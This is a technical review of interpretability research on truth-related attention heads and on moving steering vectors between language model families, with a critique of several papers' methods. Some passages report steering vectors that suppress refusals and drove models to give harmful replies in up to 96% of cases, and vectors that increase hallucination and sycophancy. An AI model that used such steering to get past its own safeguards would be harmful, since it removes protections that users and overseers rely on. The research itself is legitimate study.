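Another approach would be to give base models from several families the same tuning and then steer them. Du and colleagues came close, using versions of Llama and Mistral that others had fine-tuned on two generations of the Tülu instruction data. But they had to drop the Mistral version, and the difference in the data would have complicated the comparison anyway. A cleaner test would use the same data and prompts for every model, because instructions in the prompt can also change the truth direction.

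## Truth-related attention heads in models that share a base

Du and colleagues showed that a truth vector from a base model also works in its tuned versions. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi and colleagues looked at individual attention heads. They scored each head by how well its output separates right answers from invented ones, and found that the heads' scores are similar in a base model and its descendants. They used a base model's scores to adjust its descendants. This raised several benchmark results, but the largest gain on a text benchmark looks more like a change in answering habits than an improvement in truthfulness.

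### A score for every head

As in inference-time intervention (ITI), a head's score is the accuracy of a probe on the head's output at the last token of an answer. Unlike in ITI, each example also includes a context, either a passage of text or, for models that accept images, a picture. Half the answers are right and half are invented. The researchers average the accuracy over five rounds, holding out a different fifth of the examples for testing each time.

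Many of the text examples come from *HaluEval*, a benchmark by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023). They gave ChatGPT 10,000 questions with supporting passages and right answers, and had it write a plausible wrong answer to each question.

Choi and colleagues compared Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which other developers made by training Vicuna on images. They also compared Qwen2.5-7B with two descendants that accept images. They call each group a family, but each is a lineage, meaning a base model and its descendants.

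| Models compared | Correlation of head scores |
|---|---|
| Base model and descendants, same dataset | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants, different datasets | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Vicuna and Mistral-7B, different datasets | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The same-dataset comparisons ranged in difficulty from giving both models identical text to giving the base model a description and its descendant a picture. The different-dataset figures are better evidence of inheritance because they cannot come from quirks of a single dataset, but they are much lower. A correlation of 0.51 to 0.64 means one model's scores account for 26–41% of the variation in the other's.

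### Why Mistral's scores look unrelated

Choi and colleagues conclude that separately pretrained models do not share truthful heads. Their correlation can't establish this, because it only compares heads in the same position, such as the fifth head of layer 12 in Vicuna and in Mistral.

A head's position within a layer is arbitrary. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that a layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so reordering them doesn't change the layer's output. Suppose a layer has four heads with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and another model has the same heads in a different order, with scores of 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The two layers do the same thing, but the correlation between their scores is zero.

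Real models do differ in this way. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared small Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, and found that heads that attend to the previous token emerged at similar times in training but in different positions. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) therefore compares each head with every head in the same layer of the other model to find a match. Choi and colleagues skipped this step, but when they aligned Vicuna's probes with Mistral's mathematically, the correlation rose to about 0.3, so the two models probably have more in common than the first figure suggests.

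The near-zero correlation still means that Vicuna's list of heads would be useless in Mistral without a way to match heads between the two models, even if Mistral had equivalent ones.

### Weight changes as an explanation

Choi and colleagues attribute the inheritance to how little fine-tuning changes the weights. They measured the difference between two models with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights. Averaged over layers and heads, this difference was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants and about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

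They add that fine-tuning changed the early layers most, whereas truthful heads are mostly in the middle and later layers. They report that 16 of the top 20 heads (80%) in LLaVA-1.5 are in layers 10 to 31. But those are 22 of the model's 32 layers (69%), so 20 heads chosen at random would include at least 16 from these layers about a fifth of the time.

The comparison with Mistral is also less informative than it looks, because two separately trained models would have very different weights even if they worked in the same way. Swapping two heads in one model can increase the Frobenius norm of the weight difference without affecting what the model does. So can some changes within a head, such as multiplying its query weights by a matrix and adjusting its key weights to compensate.

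The evidence is correlational. Vicuna and LLaVA have similar weights and similar scores, but they also share their pretraining data, the order of their heads and the meaning of each number in their activations, any of which could contribute to the similar scores. A better test would check, within one lineage, whether the heads whose weights changed most also had the largest changes in score. Researchers could also restore the base model's weights in those heads and see whether the old scores return.

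Other work has tested more directly whether fine-tuned models inherit components from their base model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied how models keep track of which object is where in a story. Moving activations from one model into another showed that a group of components in the base model did the same job in three fine-tuned versions. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified a small number of heads that copy information from the context in LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and Yi models. Chat models and versions trained on longer texts used the same heads as their base models.

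*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports similar continuity between base and tuned models for heads that attend to a hint favouring one answer to a multiple-choice question. The strongest of these heads in the tuned models already ranked near the top for attention to the hinted answer in the base models. That part of the evidence is descriptive, since the researchers did not intervene on single heads in the base models.

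None of these experiments measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA or MASK, but together they make it plausible that fine-tuned models inherit heads that help them stay faithful to a context.

### What the probes may be detecting

On HaluEval, a probe could succeed by detecting the length of the answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging by the Cover* that the benchmark's invented answers average 11.2 words and its right ones 2.3. For example, Choi and colleagues show a right answer that is just "Isla Fisher" and an invented answer, to a different question, that is a 15-word sentence about a view in the Yorkshire Dales.

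A simple classifier trained on six surface features, such as length, negation and hedging, separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.973, though it was given neither the question nor the context. A head may therefore score highly only because its output reflects the length of the answer, and a fine-tuned model could inherit that property as easily as sensitivity to truth.

Answer length can't explain all the correlations, because one of the other datasets has only yes-or-no answers. Length is a bigger problem for the intervention on text models, which relies only on scores from HaluEval.

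ITI has a milder version of this problem because it ranks heads by probe accuracy on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues reached 68.9% accuracy with the same six features on the newer version of that benchmark, which has one true and one false option per question. Negation was the most useful feature, which makes sense for a benchmark about debunking myths. They released a subset of 476 questions in which these features hardly distinguish true answers from false ones, and it would be worth repeating the head rankings on that subset.

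It is also unclear whether the scores measure individual heads. In each layer, an output matrix combines the heads' results before they enter the residual stream. Choi and colleagues write that they recorded activations after this step and then split them into as many equal pieces as there are heads. By then, every number combines results from all the heads, so no piece corresponds to a single head.

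If that description is accurate, they ranked blocks of the layer's output instead of heads. The blocks would probably still correlate across models that share a base, because fine-tuning largely preserves what each number in the output represents, and reusing their scores could still help. But the results would be weak evidence about which heads matter. The published code should show whether the description is accurate.

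### Turning heads up and down

TruthProbe, the intervention that Choi and colleagues propose, adds no steering vector. It multiplies each head's output by

g = 1 + λ × norm(S)

where S is the head's score, norm(S) is a normalised version of it and λ is the strength. For HaluEval, they normalise by subtracting the average score in the head's layer. Suppose that average is 0.70 and λ is 6.

| Head's score | Normalised score | Multiplier |
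|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +0.10 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.7 |
| 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.2 |

The researchers describe this as a soft method that keeps every head active. But with λ = 6, the formula reverses the output of any head that scores more than 0.167 below its layer's average. They do not report whether this happened.

To test inheritance, they applied the scores from a base model to a tuned one. They chose λ separately for each model, so the results show whether a ranking of heads can be reused, but not whether the strength can. The search for λ used a validation set of 20% of "the full dataset". If this means all 10,000 HaluEval questions, nearly all of the validation set was also in the final test, which included every question except the 292 used for the probes. Any resulting bias is probably small, because λ was the only number tuned.

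### Accuracy below 50%

In the HaluEval test, the model sees either the right answer or an invented one, chosen at random, and has to judge whether it contains false or invented information. With scores from their base models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 34.9% to 37.4% and Vicuna from 38.9% to 48.5%, but both still did worse than guessing, which gives about 50%.

The paper also gives precision and recall, which can be used to work out how often each model gave each verdict. It counts one of the two verdicts as "positive" but does not specify which. A perfect judge would give the positive verdict in 100% of the cases where that verdict is correct and 0% of the cases where it is wrong. A judge that ignored the answer would give it equally often in both. The last column below assumes equal numbers of right and invented answers. All figures are percentages.

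| Model | Source of scores | Accuracy | Positive verdicts where correct (recall) | Positive verdicts where wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | no intervention | 38.9 | 9 | 32 |
| Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | 38.5 | 25 | 48 |
| Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B | 48.5 | 69 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no intervention | 34.9 | 13 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 13 | 38 |

The intervention raised Vicuna's recall from 9% to 69%, but Vicuna also gave the positive verdict in 72% of the cases where that was wrong, so its verdict hardly depended on whether the answer was right. Accuracy still rose because the original verdicts were wrong so often that ignoring the answer was an improvement. Always giving the same verdict would have scored slightly higher, at about 50%.

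The smaller gain in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more convincing. The model gave fewer wrong positive verdicts and no fewer correct ones. A gain of 2.5 points on more than 9,000 questions is also unlikely to be due to chance. But the model still gave the positive verdict about three times as often when that verdict was wrong as when it was correct.

A random control is essential when a model starts below 50%, because almost any disturbance that makes its verdicts more random will raise its accuracy. Choi and colleagues ran one only on a test with images, where random multipliers lowered the accuracy of two LLaVA models by 0.2 to 0.8 points. But these multipliers ranged from 0 to 2, while TruthProbe's ranged from 1 to at most 1.3 on the same test, so they disturbed the models far more than TruthProbe did. A fairer control would shuffle TruthProbe's multipliers among the heads.

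The low starting scores are odd. Li, Cheng and colleagues measured 60.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on the same task, though possibly with an earlier version of the model. They also reported 6.7% for Alpaca, which is hard to explain unless they counted unusable replies as errors. If Choi and colleagues did the same, part of their gain could come from models following the required format more often.

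LLaMA2's scores also worked much better in Vicuna than Vicuna's own scores did, which inheritance alone would not explain. The two runs used different strengths, with λ at 6 for LLaMA2's scores and 4.5 for Vicuna's. Running both at the same λ would show how much of the difference comes from the scores.

The best HaluEval result came from using Qwen2.5-7B's own scores, without reuse. These raised the model's accuracy from 26.9% to 58.9% when the probes were trained on ten times as many examples, compared with 34.7% for the smaller sample. The 24-point difference suggests that the method is sensitive to the amount of data, although Choi and colleagues present the result as evidence that it is robust. The model became better than guessing, but perhaps only because the intervention strengthened heads that track the length of the answer. Testing it on invented answers as short as the right ones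 would help rule this out.

### Small gains in models that accept images

On POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a picture, base-model scores changed the accuracy of four vision-language models by between −0.6 and +2.2 points. They worked about as well as scores from the vision-language models themselves, which supports reusing them. Recall rose in every model, by 1 to 3 points. The positive answer here is "yes", so part of the effect may be a greater tendency to say yes. On one set of images, LLaVA-1.5's recall rose by 2.3 points while its accuracy fell by 0.6.

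CHAIR measures how often a model mentions objects that are not in the picture it is describing. The table shows the percentage of captions with at least one such object.

| Model | No intervention | Base model's scores | Own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 13.4 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 13.2 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Omni | 11.4 | 10.8 | 11.0 |

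With only 500 captions per model, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The drop in LLaVA-1.5 is probably real, but a model can avoid inventing objects by mentioning fewer objects overall. The researchers do not report how many of the real objects the captions mentioned.

The largest gain with images was on GQA, a test of reasoning about pictures, where the intervention raised Qwen2.5-VL-Omni's score from 11.4% to 46.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, which shares its base, scored 57.7% without any intervention and gained only 0.2 points. The Omni model's low starting score suggests that it was failing at something more basic than reasoning, perhaps the answer format, and that the intervention happened to fix it.

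Results are more encouraging for LLaVA-Med, a medical model from Mistral's lineage that accepts images. With scores from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, its accuracy on 500 questions about CT scans rose from 48.8% to 55.0%, although the probes were trained on only 292 general-knowledge examples. A six-point gain on 500 questions is promising but needs to be replicated.

### Truth to a context and truth about the world

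TruthProbe is meant to keep a model faithful to the context it receives, which is different from making its answers true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the document says the games took place and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but unfaithful to the document.

HaluEval can't separate the two kinds of truth, because its supporting passages are meant to be accurate. A right answer agrees with both the passage and the world, and a wrong answer usually contradicts both, so a probe could learn either kind. The standard HaluEval prompt for judging answers also leaves out the passage. If Choi and colleagues used that prompt, they scored the heads with a context but tested the intervention without one.

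They tested whether the HaluEval scores transfer to truth about the world by applying them to LLaMA2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, where the model wrote its own answers and GPT-5.1 rated them from 0 to 1. Truthfulness averaged 56.4% without intervention, 56.9% with the base model's scores and 55.4% with the chat model's own. Informativeness rose from 25.6% to 27.0% with the base model's scores and 29.0% with the chat model's. The changes in truthfulness are too small to distinguish from chance, and ITI, which they ran for comparison, did only slightly better, at 57.6%.

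*One SPACE to Rule Them All* reports that fixes for factual errors often make models less faithful to their context, and that fixes for unfaithfulness often make them less factual, although the two kinds of error overlap in activation space. Faithfulness may be the more useful property in a model that summarises documents, but a gain on context-based tests is little reason to expect fewer false claims from a model that answers health questions from memory.

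### Different names, same base

LLaVA-1.5 descends from LLaMA 2 through Vicuna, so a gain in all three is still evidence from a single lineage. Choi and colleagues tested both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 but did not report whether the two models' head scores correlate, so it remains unknown whether a list of heads would carry over from one generation of a family to the next.

Someone who deploys a fine-tuned model can reasonably look to its base for head scores or a steering vector. This can save a lot of computation, since scoring the heads of LLaVA-NeXT takes about 22 times as much as scoring Vicuna's. The steering strength still needs tuning on the fine-tuned model, with a test that distinguishes more accurate answers from merely different ones.

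If a developer publishes a model's weights but doesn't disclose its base, comparing the weights with those of likely candidates should usually reveal it, because the gap between 0.03 and 1.01 is so large. A developer could hide the connection by reordering the heads, which wouldn't change the model's behaviour. A simple comparison of weights would then miss the connection, and a list of heads reused from the base would refer to the wrong ones.

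## Translating a steering vector from one family to another

A base model's truth vector works in its fine-tuned versions because their activations still share a coordinate system. Models from different families use different coordinate systems, so a researcher has to translate the vector from the source model's coordinates into the target model's. In one test with Llama, Qwen and Gemma, translated truth vectors had 44–69% of the effect of the target's own vector. Computing a new vector in the target is usually less work than translating one.

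### Why copying a vector fails

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B differ in width, the number of entries in an activation, so a vector from one can't be added to the other unchanged. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have a width of 4,096, but models can also differ in the scale of their activations. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker steered, a typical activation has a length (norm) of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

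Equal width and scale would still not be enough to transfer a steering vector between models, because each training run produces its own coordinates. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and in model A the first represents truth and the second politeness. Model B has learned the same concepts, but its activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B.

| | Model A | Model B |
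|---|---|---|
| More truthful | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| More polite | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Copying A's truth vector (1, 0) into B has no effect on B's truthfulness and makes its answers ruder. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a copied vector will usually be almost at right angles to every direction of interest, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 in size.

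In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) copied vectors between the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have the same width. The tests had two options per question. A copied vector meant to raise Llama 2's probability of choosing hallucinated answers lowered it from 81% to 52%, and most of the other copied vectors also left the models near 50%. A merely irrelevant vector should have left the answers roughly unchanged, so the copied ones were probably too strong for the target model as well as misdirected.

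Coordinates also differ between models of different sizes in the same family, so *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, fits a map between a smaller model and a larger one.

### Fitting a map between two models

The usual remedy has three steps:

1. The researcher runs the same texts through both models and records an activation from each, h_A and h_B, for every text.
2. Least squares finds the matrix T and the offset c that best predict one from the other, h_B ≈ h_A T + c.
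3. The researcher multiplies the steering vector by the matrix, v_B = v_A T, and adds the result to the target's activations at a suitable strength.

The offset drops out in the last step because a steering vector is a difference between activations, and c is the same for both. Suppose c is zero in the toy example, and one text has activations (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, while another has (0, 1) in A and (−1, 0) in B. These two texts are enough to determine the quarter turn. Mapping between real models takes far more texts. A map from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B has 4,096 × 3,584 entries, almost 15 million, and with fewer than about 4,096 texts, infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which penalises large entries.

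An orthogonal map, also called a Procrustes map, is more restricted. Between models of equal width it can only rotate or reflect, so it preserves all lengths and angles. This makes it less likely to fit noise, but it can't correct for stretching. If the first number is three times as large in B as in A, the map should turn the direction (1, 1) by 27 degrees to (3, 1) but leave (1, 0) unchanged, which no rotation or reflection can do.

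*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a Procrustes map to transfer vectors between language models. These vectors push a model towards particular words. The paper compares the transferred vectors with a random direction and with vectors mapped by a rotation fitted to deliberately mismatched words. Both are useful controls for any test of this kind.

Probes need a different translation from steering vectors. Suppose B's first number is ten times A's. A push of (1, 1) in A should become (10, 1) in B, but a probe that adds A's two numbers should give B's first number a weight of 0.1. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fit a second map, from target to source, for moving probes. When they moved Gemma's truth vector as if it were a probe, it had no useful effect in Llama or Qwen. With a Procrustes map, the two translations are the same.

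### Near-perfect transfer that may be built in

Huang and colleagues fitted least-squares maps between Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B and used them to transfer steering vectors for eleven concepts, including refusal, corrigibility, happiness and fear. Honesty was not tested. The closest concepts were hallucination and sycophancy, and both vectors were meant to increase the unwanted behaviour.

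The mapped vectors worked about as well as the target model's own. On hallucination, the two kinds of vector gave results within 0.3 percentage points of each other in all three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where neither raised the probability of hallucinated answers.

But such close agreement may follow from how they fitted the map. They used the same texts that had produced the vector, at most 1,000 pairs per concept, so there were fewer activations than dimensions. A least-squares map can then normally reproduce every one of the target's activations exactly. It therefore reproduces the average difference between the target's positive and negative texts, and for seven of the concepts, including hallucination, that difference is the target's own steering vector. The result would have been the same even if the two models had represented hallucination in unrelated ways.

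A second experiment is more informative because the map was fitted on texts about one concept and then used to move the vector for another. The table shows the percentage of replies to 50 harmful requests that a classifier judged harmful when the vector was meant to make the model comply. Cells with two figures give one for each possible source model.

| Target | Unsteered | Own vector | Map from the same texts | Map from another concept |
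|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 96 | 96, 96 | 94, 36 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 | 88 | 90, 88 | 42, 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 100 | 96, 98 | 38, 64 |

Vectors carry over between these models, since even the weakest result is far above the unsteered level. But they lose at least a third of their effect in five of six cases.

Results for the other concepts were mixed. Huang and colleagues count 17 failures in 216 cases with maps from another concept. However, their table has 108 comparisons, and the mapped vector did worse than no steering in 22 of them. Sixteen of those 22 are among the 42 scores for written answers. Many of the failures and many of the successes are small enough to be noise. In written answers, the hallucination vector had a clear effect only in Qwen2.

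They also report that a harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B made Qwen2-7B give harmful replies up to 88% of the time, although Qwen2-0.5B itself never exceeded 54% with the same vector. They call this weak-to-strong transfer. Qwen2-7B's own vector also reached 88%. The map was again fitted on the texts used to build the vector, so the mapped vector was probably a mixture of Qwen2-7B's own activation differences.

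### Truth vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by fitting their ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences. They then moved difference-of-means truth vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each TruthfulQA question, they measured how much steering shifted the model's preference from the most likely false answer towards the true one. As in their comparison of probing and steering, every vector had the same side effect on neutral text. The table gives each transferred vector's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target model's own vector.

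| Vector from | Used in Llama | Used in Qwen | Used in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 100 | 64 | 44 |
| Qwen | 54 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemma | 62 | 69 | 100 |

This is direct evidence that a truth vector can be reused across separately pretrained families, although it loses about a third to a half of its effect. The effects are modest in absolute terms because the steering was gentle. The target model's own vector multiplied the odds of the true answer against the most likely false one by 1.4 to 1.8, and the mapped vectors multiplied them by 1.2 to 1.5. Sadeghi and Becker did not report how many answers changed.

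Some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models. The maps predicted 48–70% of the variation in the target model's activations on new neutral texts, but only 13–26% on the TruthfulQA texts. Fitting the maps on questions and answers might therefore preserve more of the effect.

The truth experiment had no random direction for comparison, but a related experiment did. Sadeghi and Becker computed a vector that makes a model more likely to answer "I don't know" to trivia questions, then moved it between the same models. The table shows how much each vector raised the share of "I don't know" answers, in percentage points, on questions where the unsteered model had given an unstable wrong answer.

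| Target | Own vector | Mapped vectors | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 13 (from Qwen), 14 (from Gemma) | 7 |
| Qwen | 30 | 12 (from Llama), 24 (from Gemma) | 9 |
| Gemma | 18 | 10 (from Llama), 7 (from Qwen) | 1 |

Llama's vector had little more effect in Qwen than a random direction did. After subtracting the random direction's effect, the mapped vectors kept between about 14% and 71% of the effect of the target model's own vector. The 44–69% reported for truthfulness could also be too high if a random direction would have produced part of that effect.

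*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets a stricter standard for vectors mapped between families. It compares each vector with controls of the same length: a random direction, an orthogonal direction, and one from the wrong layer or source. It counts the vector's effect as specific only if every control produces less than half that effect.

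Other researchers have used different methods to move vectors and probes between models. Sadeghi and Becker cite *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) among earlier work that used linear maps and small neural networks called autoencoders to move steering vectors between model sizes and families.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains a shared dictionary in which each feature has one direction in Llama and another in Qwen. To translate a Llama vector, it averages the Qwen directions, weighting each by the vector's similarity to the corresponding Llama direction. The paper reports that a sycophancy vector transferred from Llama to Qwen this way.

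*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) maps between many layers of the two models at once. This could help because the best layer to steer differs between models, as Herbster and colleagues found. The paper tests its maps on vectors that suppress refusals and on probes that detect hallucinated trivia answers.

### What a map learns from ordinary text

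Experiments within single families show that a map can work well for one concept and fail for a similar one. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between models of different sizes, including Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They then used the maps to transfer vectors that make a model reply in another language even without an instruction to do so. The table shows the percentage of Gemma-2-9B's replies to 163 prompts that were in the intended language, for six of the twenty languages.

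| Language | Own vector | Vector from Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 |
| Danish | 65 | 14 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 |
| French | 9 | 69 |

The German and Spanish vectors transferred well, but the Greek vector lost almost all of its effect. In French, the mapped vector did far better than the model's own vector. Chen and colleagues had fitted the map on web text, and transfer tended to work better for languages that are more common there. A least-squares map is most accurate along directions in which its training texts vary a lot, and English web pages contain very little Greek.

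The same could happen with honesty. Few Wikipedia sentences show someone lying under pressure, so a map fitted on Wikipedia text may miss the direction that separates honest from dishonest replies, even if both models have such a direction.

Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well than those for common languages. The mapped vectors helped with some instructions, but none beat the target model's own vectors, and transfer from the small model to the large one was generally weak. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. They computed the instruction vectors at the end of chat prompts, where such tokens are common, but fitted the map on web text, which has none. Góral and colleagues also computed their honesty vectors at the last token of a prompt, so the data used to fit a map for such vectors should probably include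 chat-formatted prompts.

These were also relatively easy cases, because the models in each pair came from the same developer and split text into tokens the same way. Llama and Qwen come from different developers and split text differently.

### Aligning Vicuna's heads with Mistral's

The only truth-related evidence of this kind for Mistral concerns attention heads. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi and colleagues tested whether Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B share truthful heads after all. They used a Procrustes map, the single rotation that best aligned Vicuna's probe weights with Mistral's. They then ran the rotated probes on Mistral's heads and compared the resulting scores with Mistral's own. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31, still well below the correlations within Vicuna's lineage.

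Choi and colleagues conclude that the low correlation between families is largely due to different coordinates. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation, so it supports the weaker claim that different coordinates are part of the reason. The method also pairs heads by position, which is arbitrary. Shuffling Vicuna's heads before fitting the rotation would show how much of the increase comes from the fitting itself.

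This alignment would not save work, because it requires Mistral's own probes, which already give the ranking of Mistral's heads. Choi and colleagues did not use the aligned scores to steer Mistral, so it is unknown whether doing so would make its answers more truthful.

### When a map is worth the cost

Fitting a map requires activations from both models, while computing a new vector requires them only from the target. Sadeghi and Becker ran 16,000 texts through each model to fit and check their maps, or 32,000 runs for each pair of models. They computed each truth vector from 2,944 labelled answers. If every text took equally long, a map would have to translate about eleven vectors before it saved any computation, and the translated vectors would still be weaker than new ones.

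A map usually doesn't save labelling either, because whoever computed the source vector already has labelled texts and can run them through the target model. This is quick for models of this size. Choi and colleagues needed 10–20 minutes on one graphics processor to process about 10,000 texts and train a probe for every head of a text model. Other methods need less data. Herbster and colleagues computed their honesty vectors from 50 scenarios.

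Using a mapped vector also requires choosing a layer and a strength in the new model. Huang and colleagues chose the strength by hand for four of their concepts. Chen and colleagues recalculated the strength for each target model using example texts in the intended language, so they still needed labelled examples for each one.

Maps make more sense when the original data are not available, for instance if a developer publishes a vector but not the texts used to make it. They can also help with things that take a lot of computation to train. Chen and colleagues used a map to transfer a sparse autoencoder, a large dictionary of a model's features, from a small Pythia model to a bigger one. Starting from the transferred version cut the computation needed to train the bigger model's autoencoder to a high standard by 30–50%, after counting the computation used for the map.

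Maps may be more useful for detecting falsehoods than for preventing them. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, truth probes moved between families kept 81–91% of their advantage over guessing, measured by AUROC. These figures somewhat overstate how well the probes transferred, because the original probes were nearly perfect, and such a probe can lose much of its ability to separate true from false before its AUROC falls far. But on a measure without this ceiling effect, the truth probes still kept a larger share of their performance than the steering vectors did in every pair of models.
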